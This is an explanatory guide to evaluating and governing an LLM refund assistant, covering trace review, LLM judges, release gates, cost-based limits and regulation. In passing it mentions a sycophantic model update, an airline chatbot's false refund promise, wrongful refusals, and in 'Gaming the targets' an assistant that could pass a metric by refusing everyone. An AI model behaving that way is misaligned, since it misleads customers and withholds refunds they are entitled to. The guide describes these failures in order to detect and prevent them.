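*AI Evals* recommends reading at least 100 new traces in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 unusual ones a week in between. A new product needs a full analysis every week until its failures settle into a pattern, while a mature one may need it only monthly. The team should also repeat the analysis after a major change, an incident, a burst of complaints or an unexplained movement in a metric. OpenAI's update needed a response within days, so a fixed schedule would have been too slow.

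To check its judge, the refund team can have it regrade the same 100 expert-labelled traces each day. If the verdicts change by more than they usually vary between runs, something about the judge has changed. This test won't show whether the judge can handle new kinds of reply, so each week the expert should also label some fresh traces without seeing the judge's verdicts. These should include conversations that the judge passed, because reviewing only the rejected ones won't reveal the failures it missed. After any change to the judge's model or prompt, or a large change to the assistant, the team should remeasure the judge's error rates before trusting its chart.

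### Adding a live failure to the regression set

Suppose the expert finds that the assistant refused a gift card refund that the policy allows. The team could add the case to its regression set like this:

1. Save the conversation, the prompt and the tool results. Remove personal details, and check that the edited case still causes the failure.
2. Write down what counts as a pass, if possible as a code check. Here, the assistant must call the refund tool for the right amount.
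3. Run the case many times on the current version, and record how often it fails.
4. Add a similar case with the opposite answer, such as a gift card request that came too late. Otherwise, a version that approves every gift card refund would pass.
5. Repair the fault, rerun both cases and the rest of the set, and watch the live failure rate for gift cards.

The team needs to save only a few representative cases of each failure mode, which keeps the set small enough to run after every change.

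*AI Evals* recommends running an eval less often, or retiring it, once everything passes, especially if it uses an expensive judge. This advice should be applied carefully to regression cases, because they are supposed to pass. A code check for refunds after day 30 costs almost nothing to run, so a team could keep it for years. The team could retire a judge that checks a minor point of style after a few months without a failure. An expensive check for a serious failure may still be worth running before each release.

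As the team adds and removes cases, the overall pass rate can no longer be compared with earlier ones. A fall from 98% to 91% may mean only that the team added ten hard cases.

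## How do measurements lead to binding decisions?

A control chart can show the refund team that failures have risen, but somebody has to decide whether to withdraw the new version, put staff on the affected conversations or wait. If the team starts discussing this only after the alarm, the assistant keeps making mistakes while they talk. In a governance loop, the team agrees beforehand which measurements trigger which decisions and who makes them, then measures again to see whether the decisions worked.

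### Who answers for a chatbot's mistake

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about a refund. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the lower fare, but Air Canada did not grant a partial refund.

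Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part against another. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it owed $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

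The tribunal's decisions don't bind the courts. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so it may not have involved an LLM. Sookman (2024) describes the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools.

The refund shop should still assume that it may have to honour a wrong promise, which would cost as much as a wrong payment. Dated records of what the shop tested and repaired could help show reasonable care. Nobody can say how much testing would be enough, because Air Canada offered no such evidence and the tribunal didn't have to decide.

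### Owners, exceptions and rollbacks

The refund team might divide responsibility like this (the roles and limits are invented). In this example, a severe failure is a payment to the wrong person, a disclosure of another customer's details, or a wrong promise or refusal involving more than $200.

| Measurement | Owner | Limit (share of conversations) | Action above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions on refunds of $200 or less | Refunds manager | 6% | Staff check the affected kind of request |
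| Severe failures | Operations director | 0.5% | Restore the previous version |
| Hand-overs to staff | Support manager | 15% | Engineers review the hand-over instructions |

The engineer who wrote a prompt can run the tests on it, but shouldn't decide whether a failed test matters. US banks have long separated similar roles. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, the independence to be objective and the standing to get it changed.

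Sometimes the shop will want to release a version that hasn't met its limits, perhaps because the vendor is about to retire the old model. Similarly, under the banking guidance, a bank that urgently needs a model before anyone has finished validating it should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The refund shop could let the operations director grant a written exception for minor failures, for at most two weeks and 5% of traffic, but allow no exceptions for severe failures.

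A rollback should need fewer approvals than a release, since failures accumulate while people wait for a signature. For example, the engineer on duty could restore the old version whenever an expert confirms at least five severe failures in the week's random sample of 1,400 conversations. If the true rate of severe failures were 0.1%, this rule would trigger a rollback by chance in about one week in 70. At a rate of 0.5%, it would trigger one in 83% of weeks.

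The refund team also needs a record of each test. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, an article in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, suggests recording the system and version, the date, who ran the test, the method, the findings, the decision, the remaining risk, the named person who accepts that risk, and the date of the next review. The team should keep the same record for failed versions and for every exception.

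### A limit based on cost

The 6% limit comes from comparing the cost of wrong decisions with the cost of preventing them. Suppose staff could check every conversation before the assistant's decision takes effect. Each check takes five minutes and costs $2.50, staff catch 90% of wrong decisions, and a wrong decision costs $45 on average. (These figures are invented.) If the assistant is wrong in a share p of conversations, the average cost per conversation is

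without checks: p × $45

with checks: $2.50 + 0.1 × p × $45

The two are equal when 0.9 × p × $45 = $2.50, which gives p = 6.2%. The general formula is

break-even failure rate = cost of a check / (share of errors caught × cost of an error)

Above this rate, checking every conversation costs less than letting the assistant decide alone. The team rounds the limit down to 6%. At a 3% failure rate, unchecked errors would cost $13,500 a week, while checking all 10,000 conversations would cost $25,000, plus the cost of any errors that staff miss.

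| Average cost of an error | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|
| $45 | 6.2% |
| $200 | 1.4% |
| $500 | 0.56% |
| $2,000 | 0.14% |

The falling rates support the shop's rule that staff must handle refunds above $200. The same calculation can show which smaller requests need checking. If the assistant is wrong in 20% of gift card conversations and 4% of the others, a check prevents an average loss of $8.10 in a gift card conversation and $1.62 in any other. If each check costs $2.50, staff should check only the gift card conversations.

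The result depends on which costs the team counts. A wrongful refusal saves the shop money, so a calculation that used only the shop's accounts would count it as a gain. The refund team therefore counts the customer's loss as if it were the shop's own. Other harms, such as the disclosure of someone's address, have no obvious price. The team estimates that a severe failure costs $500 on average, which gives a break-even rate of 0.56%. Because it doesn't trust the estimate, it sets a stricter limit of 0.5%.

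### A release gate for the refund assistant

A release gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that a new version must satisfy before it reaches users. The simplest gate compares the observed failure rate with the limit, so a version with 3 wrong decisions in 100 conversations would pass. But a version with a true failure rate of 6% has a 14% chance of making 3 or fewer wrong decisions in 100 conversations.

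The refund team instead compares the limit with an upper bound on the failure rate. This is the highest rate at which a sample would still contain so few failures at least 5% of the time, the same reasoning that gives the rule of three when there are no failures. The gate has five conditions:

1. All ordinary software tests pass, and the new version passes repeated trials of every regression case for a severe failure.
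2. Once the engineers have stopped making changes, a colleague draws 600 random recent requests that played no part in development. The new version handles them on a test system, and an expert grades the results.
3. The upper bound for minor failures (wrong decisions on refunds of $200 or less) is below 6%. This allows at most 26 in 600.
4. The upper bound for severe failures is below 0.5%. This allows none in 600.
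5. The upper bound for hand-overs is below 15%. This allows at most 75 in 600.

These invented results show what the gate does with different versions, assuming that each meets the other conditions:

| Sample | Minor failures | Upper bound | Severe failures | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 7.6% | 0 | 3.0% | Hold |
| 600 | 18 | 4.4% | 0 | 0.498% | Release |
| 600 | 18 | 4.4% | 1 | 0.79% | Hold |
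| 600 | 30 | 6.7% | 0 | 0.498% | Hold |
| 600 | 60 | 12.3% | 0 | 0.498% | Reject |

A gate that used the observed rates would have released the first four versions. The team rejects the last one because even the lower bound on its minor-failure rate, about 8%, is above the limit. "Hold" means the evidence doesn't yet show whether the version meets its limits.

A severe failure rate just under 0.5% would still mean almost 50 severe failures a week. The team therefore sends only 5% of the traffic to a new version at first, which would limit severe failures at that rate to two or three a week. An expert reads all 500 of the new version's conversations each week. After six weeks without a severe failure, the team could rule out a rate above about 0.1% and increase the version's share of the traffic.

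### What happens with too little data

No version can pass the gate with 100 cases, because even a result with no severe failures leaves an upper bound of 3% on their rate, six times the limit. The team can grade more cases or use the new version in a way that needs less evidence. Princeton University notes in its comment on NIST's draft guidance that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone. The refund assistant could draft decisions for staff to approve, and each approval or correction would give the team another labelled case.

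The gate will also hold back some good versions. A version with a true severe failure rate of 0.1% has a 45% chance of at least one severe failure in 600 cases. If the team grades 1,260 cases instead, it can allow up to two severe failures under the same limit, and this version meets that condition 87% of the time. The team has to choose the larger sample beforehand, because adding cases only after a bad result is a form of peeking.

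These bounds assume that an expert grades every case. If an LLM judge grades the cases, the bounds must also allow for the judge's errors.

### What outside frameworks require

A shop that wants outside guidance on testing has several documents to choose from. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and added two drafts in 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the first, NIST AI 800-2, and NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces the second. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The EU AI Act is a law, and the banking guidance comes from three US regulators. In December 2026 they compare as follows:

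| Document | Status | Binding? | Covers LLM applications? | Asks for statistics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Final, 2023 | No | Yes | Measures of uncertainty, but no set method or limit |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, comments closed in March | No | Yes, for automated benchmarks | Yes |
| NIST AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | Draft, comments closed in October | No | Yes | Mainly process |
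| ISO/IEC 42001 | Final, 2023 | Only if a contract requires it | Yes | Process only |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Only for high-risk uses | Yes, but sets no figures |
| US banking guidance | In effect since April 2026 | No | No | Comparison with the bank's own thresholds |

Of the six, only the EU AI Act has a binding statistical requirement. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before release. The refund team's gate has this form. The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life, and providers to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy, sample size or confidence level.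 Article 72 also requires providers to collect, document and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, according to Standard Intelligence's *Post-Market Monitoring*.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements and gave the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, lists employment decisions, education, credit and insurance among the high-risk uses. An LLM application that ranks job applicants would therefore have to comply from 2 December 2027. An ordinary refund assistant probably falls outside these rules, but a shop with customers in the EU must tell them that they are dealing with an AI system. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026.

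The Federal Reserve guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It states that regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can act against unsafe practices. For the models it does cover, it recommends that banks compare outputs with real outcomes and consider changes when performance moves outside their own thresholds. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which issued the guidance jointly, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

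NIST AI 800-2 gives the most direct statistical advice on language models. The news site ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and carefully qualified claims. The draft covers running benchmarks, so a shop would have to adapt it to live conversations and its own refund policy. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, covers the statistical models.

The other documents mostly describe a process. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to decide what to measure, how and when, then to audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An organisation can be certified for this, but certification doesn't show that its assistant has a low failure rate. In a 2025 outline for a testing standard, NIST said it didn't expect to recommend specific methods because the field was changing quickly. General wording keeps a standard from going out of date, but it also lets two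 companies follow it with very different amounts of evidence.

### Gaming the targets

A team can pair each numerical limit with a limit on another measure that gets worse when someone meets the first by a shortcut. This helps with Goodhart's law, which critics of numerical limits often cite and which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the gate counted only wrongful payments, an assistant could pass by refusing everyone. If it also counted wrongful refusals, the assistant could still pass by sending every customer to staff. The limit on hand-overs prevents this.

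People can also choose easier tests. *AI Evals* warns against aiming for a high pass rate, because an application that passes everything probably isn't facing hard enough tests. It suggests that a 70% pass rate may be more informative. That advice suits tests designed to find weaknesses. A gate instead needs cases drawn at random from real requests after the engineers have finished. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a similar NIST programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen.

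Even when test cases are drawn at random, a version that fails slightly too often will eventually pass by luck if the team keeps testing it on fresh samples. The owner should see the record of earlier failed attempts and ask what changed before allowing another.

The choice of grader can also distort what an evaluation measures. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that automation favours what a machine can easily score over what the evaluator wants to know. It recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. For the refund team, this means an expert should keep grading whether refusals are considerate, even if software can only count their words.

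### Paperwork instead of reading

People can complete the forms a governance loop produces without learning anything about the product. A contributor to Corporate Compliance Insights describes organisations that became very good at proving they had completed an assessment without showing that they had assessed the right risk. The contributor sees TEVV-Athlon as an attempt to avoid this, because an organisation states its objectives before deciding what to measure, how to measure it and what the results mean. The framework is still a draft, so there is little evidence yet that it works better.

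A company still needs records, because it can hardly show reasonable care without them. The refund team can keep them short and link them to the traces. Before signing a release, the owner would read every severe failure and ten random minor ones, then write a sentence on how each kind of failure affected the customer. The owner should also be able to block a version that meets every limit, because good measurements can miss a problem, as they did with OpenAI's sycophantic update.

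### Averages that hide severe failures

Managers often want a single number, but that number can favour the more harmful version. Suppose two versions each handle 600 conversations. Version A makes 18 minor errors and no severe ones, while version B makes 6 minor errors and 2 severe ones. Version B is right 98.7% of the time and version A 97%. But if a minor error costs $45 and a severe one costs $500, version B's errors cost $1,270 and version A's cost $810.

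Princeton University recommends that evaluators report the worst outcomes and the range of severity alongside the average. The refund team could weight failures by cost and report one number, but that number would depend heavily on the $500 estimate, and a large enough fall in minor errors could offset a payment to the wrong person. Setting a separate limit for each type of failure avoids both problems.

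Each additional binding limit makes it harder for a good version to pass. If a version has a 90% chance of meeting each of five independent limits, it has only a 59% chance of meeting all five. The team should therefore keep the number of binding limits small and use its other measurements to decide which traces to read.

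## Is disciplined evaluation worth its cost?

When the refund team labels replies or grades cases for a release, it has less time for new features. The work is worth that time if it prevents enough failures that the team would otherwise have missed.

### Evidence that evaluation improves products

A good test would assign similar teams at random to work with or without evals, then have outsiders measure how often each product fails. Manglik and colleagues' experiment covers only part of this, because all its engineers received a report on the agent's failures.

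Controlled experiments also support individual techniques, such as Hu and Tang's rescoring of winning prompts on fresh cases. These techniques make a team's measurements more accurate, but the team could still build the wrong product.

Company cases are closer to real work but have no comparison group. Nurture Boss's gain in handling dates is too large to dismiss, although other improvements may have contributed. Anthropic reports that Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, built evals around three aims: don't break things, do what the user asked, and do it well. Bolt, whose agent builds apps, already had many users when it added an eval system, which took three months. Anthropic gives no failure rates from before and after, so these two cases show only that the companies thought the work worth doing. Anthropic also reports that teams with evals can upgrade to a new model in days, while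 others face weeks of testing. That would save a lot of time, but Anthropic sells the models and gives no figures to support the claim.

The strongest claims for disciplined evaluation come from practitioners and have the weakest evidence behind them. Husain says that teams with well-designed tools for viewing their data improve their products ten times faster. The programmer Simon Willison calls a robust approach to evals the most important difference between reliable AI systems and hopeful guesswork (Willison, in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*). The host of Lenny's Podcast (2025) called building evals "the highest ROI activity you can engage in" in an episode with Husain and Shankar, who teach a paid course on the subject. People who have worked on many projects are a good source on what tends to go wrong, but they would need to compare similar teams to support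 a figure such as ten times.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because companies keep their data private. Even *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, a 2026 paper that applies a statistical method to real AI projects, provides a synthetic example instead of the project materials.

### How common the methods are

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies linked to a startup accelerator. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and nine relied on inspecting a few model examples by hand. Three ran structured test sets automatically, and another six used feedback from A/B tests, which the survey ranks as more advanced. At 19 companies, developers did the testing as a side task.

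Seventeen of the 27 companies surveyed (63%) had little confidence that their updates improved the product. Even if the companies were a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval would be 44% to 78%. Lu and colleagues link the high confidence of seven other companies to their established evaluation systems. But the survey combines confidence and evaluation in one answer, so it can't show that one led to the other, and a confident team may still have a poor product.

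For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in production or pilot use. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human checking, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. All these agents had reached users, so a team can launch without a formal test set. The study doesn't show whether agents launched without one fail more often than others, and its main analysis leaves out agents that never reached users.

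*In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone*, by the software engineer Tian Pan (2025), cites a higher figure from a survey by LangChain, which sells evaluation tools. In that survey, 52% of organisations ran offline evals and 37% ran evals on live traffic. The surveys reached different people and asked different questions, so their figures don't show a trend.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers read 445 papers that introduced LLM benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that 16.0% used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. People often cite this figure to show how rare statistical practice is. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* repeats it as the share that ran statistical tests, but it also includes papers that only gave error bars.

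The 16% figure applies to academics, who publish benchmarks for other people's models and lose nothing if a model ranks one place too high. Product teams test their own applications, suffer the consequences of their mistakes and seldom publish their methods. They might be more or less careful than the academics.

### The case for relying on judgement

The best-known example of informal evaluation is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Latent Space's 2025 podcast interview *Claude Code*, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained why the team chose to let the model search a customer's code repeatedly with ordinary tools. He said this beat the alternatives "by a lot", a judgement he described as "mostly vibes", with some internal benchmarks. The team also had practical reasons to avoid the main alternative, which needed an index of the code that could go out of date and would be a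 security risk to store.

This was a reasonable way to decide, because people can see a large difference without many cases. Suppose a change improves the pass rate by 30 points and the two versions disagree on 40% of cases. By the formula for paired comparisons, 27 cases give an 80% chance of detecting the gain. For the same chance of detecting a 2-point gain when the versions disagree on 8% of cases, a team needs about 1,560. Many changes early in a product's life make a large difference.

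Daily use and product data also measure things that evals miss, such as whether people want a feature that passes its evals. Cat Wu, a member of the Claude Code team, told Willison in July 2026 that a new feature goes to Anthropic's own staff first, and reaches customers only if enough staff use it and keep using it (Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*).

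Evals also need upkeep as models improve. According to Anthropic, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, rose from 40% to over 80% in a year, so a test that takes months to build may soon be too easy. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had prompts and evaluations so closely tied to one model's behaviour that a newer model could break the agent, and they kept old models running alongside new ones.

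Evaluation also takes time. Wu said the time needed to build good evals holds customers back more than a lack of tools does. According to a summary by Transcripts Wiki, the AI engineer Chip Huyen argues that a team should build a new feature instead of another eval if the feature would do more for users. A team may also spend the time and still get a bad eval. Shankar said on Lenny's Podcast that some people turned against evals after doing them badly and losing trust in the results.

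### Replies to the sceptics

In Transcripts Wiki's summary, *Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar on Evals*, Shankar replies that coding tools benefit from the extensive evals that model developers have already run on programming tasks. She adds that any team that uses its product, watches engagement and looks into what went wrong is doing error analysis, even if the team doesn't call it that. Ankur Goyal, who runs a company that sells eval software, likewise calls vibe checks a form of eval in *Evals are the new PRD*.

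The first reply is a good reason not to generalise from coding tools. The second is true but settles little, because if all use of a product counts as evaluation, no team could be a counterexample. In practice, people disagree about when a team should start recording and counting its findings and rerunning the same cases.

Informal judgement works unusually well for coding tools. The engineers who build them use them all day and can recognise bad code, and Pan and colleagues note that compilers and test suites give quick feedback. Few other products have these advantages. One team in their study builds an agent for insurance approvals and learns of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. The refund team doesn't use its own assistant the way customers do, and customers who receive too much money don't report it.

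The leading coding teams have also adopted formal evals. Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team now runs its whole eval set on each new model before switching. When a code change causes an incident, the team adds that change to the eval set for its automatic code reviewer. After more than six months of this work, the automatic reviewer checks some less critical changes without a human, so evals have saved human reviewers' time as well as catching errors. Wu still isn't completely confident that a change to the prompt is an improvement. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) describes a benchmark built from requests by the engineers of Cursor, another coding tool. Cursor's team runs new models through this benchmark and scores whether they understood what the user wanted, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*.

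These histories support starting informally and adding evals as the product grows, but not dropping informal use afterwards, since both staff and evals missed the faults in Claude Code in early 2026.

Applications still need testing as models improve. Lu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in several commercial agent products on 94 tasks from real companies. It scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex, so the software around the model made an 11-point difference. Some evals, such as the code check for refunds after day 30, also remain useful when the model is replaced.

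### What the work costs

*AI Evals* reports that Husain and Shankar spent 60–80% of development time on their projects on error analysis and evaluation. They spent most of that time understanding failures rather than building automatic checks. Other teams may need a smaller share, since companies probably hire evaluation specialists when they have evaluation problems. The figure also includes work that any team would have to do. Husain and Shankar compare evaluation to debugging, which teams don't usually list as a separate expense.

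The cost of a single eval is easier to estimate. Suppose the refund team wants an LLM judge to detect forbidden promises, with experts costing $60 an hour and engineers $100.

| Item | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| 150 expert labels at five minutes each | $750 |
| Two days of an engineer's time to build and test the judge | $1,600 |
| Upkeep, one hour a week each for the expert and the engineer | $8,320 |
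| Judge calls, 1,400 a week at one cent each | $728 |
| Total | $11,398 |

The total is about $219 a week. Judge calls make up 6% of it, so a cheaper judge model would save little. Halving the upkeep would save over a third.

### A break-even point for one eval

An eval saves money only when somebody acts on its results, for example by repairing a fault or holding back a bad version. The team can therefore ask what share of the failures the eval has to prevent to pay for itself:

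break-even share = weekly cost of the eval / (failures per week × loss per failure)

If the assistant makes forbidden promises in 2% of its 10,000 weekly conversations and each costs $45, the shop loses $9,000 a week. The eval pays for itself if it prevents 219/9,000, or 2.4%, of these failures, which is about five a week. The answer changes with the failure rate and the size of the shop:

| Conversations per week | Failure rate | Weekly loss | Share the eval must prevent |
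|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | $9,000 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | $900 | 24% |
| 200 | 2% | $180 | More than 100% |

The middle row shows why the team should try the obvious repair first. If adding one sentence to the prompt cuts the failure rate to 0.2%, the judge can save much less. The small shop in the last row would lose money on the judge even if it prevented every failure. The shop could still afford a code check for late payments, which might take half a day to write and need almost no upkeep.

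The share of failures an eval prevents is the hardest number to find, and the surveys and company cases don't include it. A team can collect its own evidence by keeping a log of the problems its evals catch, the repairs and the likely losses avoided, as *AI Evals* suggests. The log should count only problems that nobody would have noticed otherwise. A post on Steve's Blog proposes an easy way to test whether an eval can catch anything. An engineer brings back a failure the team has already fixed and checks whether the score changes. If it doesn't, the eval probably isn't preventing any failures.

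### When a light version is enough

In the smallest evaluation process *AI Evals* recommends, one person who understands the users reads 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. This takes 30 minutes, which costs $30 at the expert's rate above. A random sample of 50 outputs would almost certainly include a failure that affects 10% of conversations, but would have about a 36% chance of missing one that affects 2%.

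Informal checks are enough when failures do little harm, are easy to reverse and are visible to somebody who can correct them. Examples include a prototype, an assistant that suggests product names, and a tool that summarises meetings for the ten people who attended them. Huyen also accepts informal checks for low-stakes features whose results the team can see directly, but not for products whose scale could make failures catastrophic.

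A light version of evaluation can be unsafe even for an application with few users. An agent that changes the payroll for 30 employees has little traffic, but one mistake could be expensive and go unnoticed for a month. It needs strict limits in code and human approval of each change more than it needs a large eval set, because its traffic provides too few cases to establish a low failure rate.

The refund shop could start with the light version while its assistant only drafts replies for staff to approve. Once the assistant pays customers without approval, staff no longer see each mistake before it costs money, so the shop needs random samples, tested graders and a release gate.
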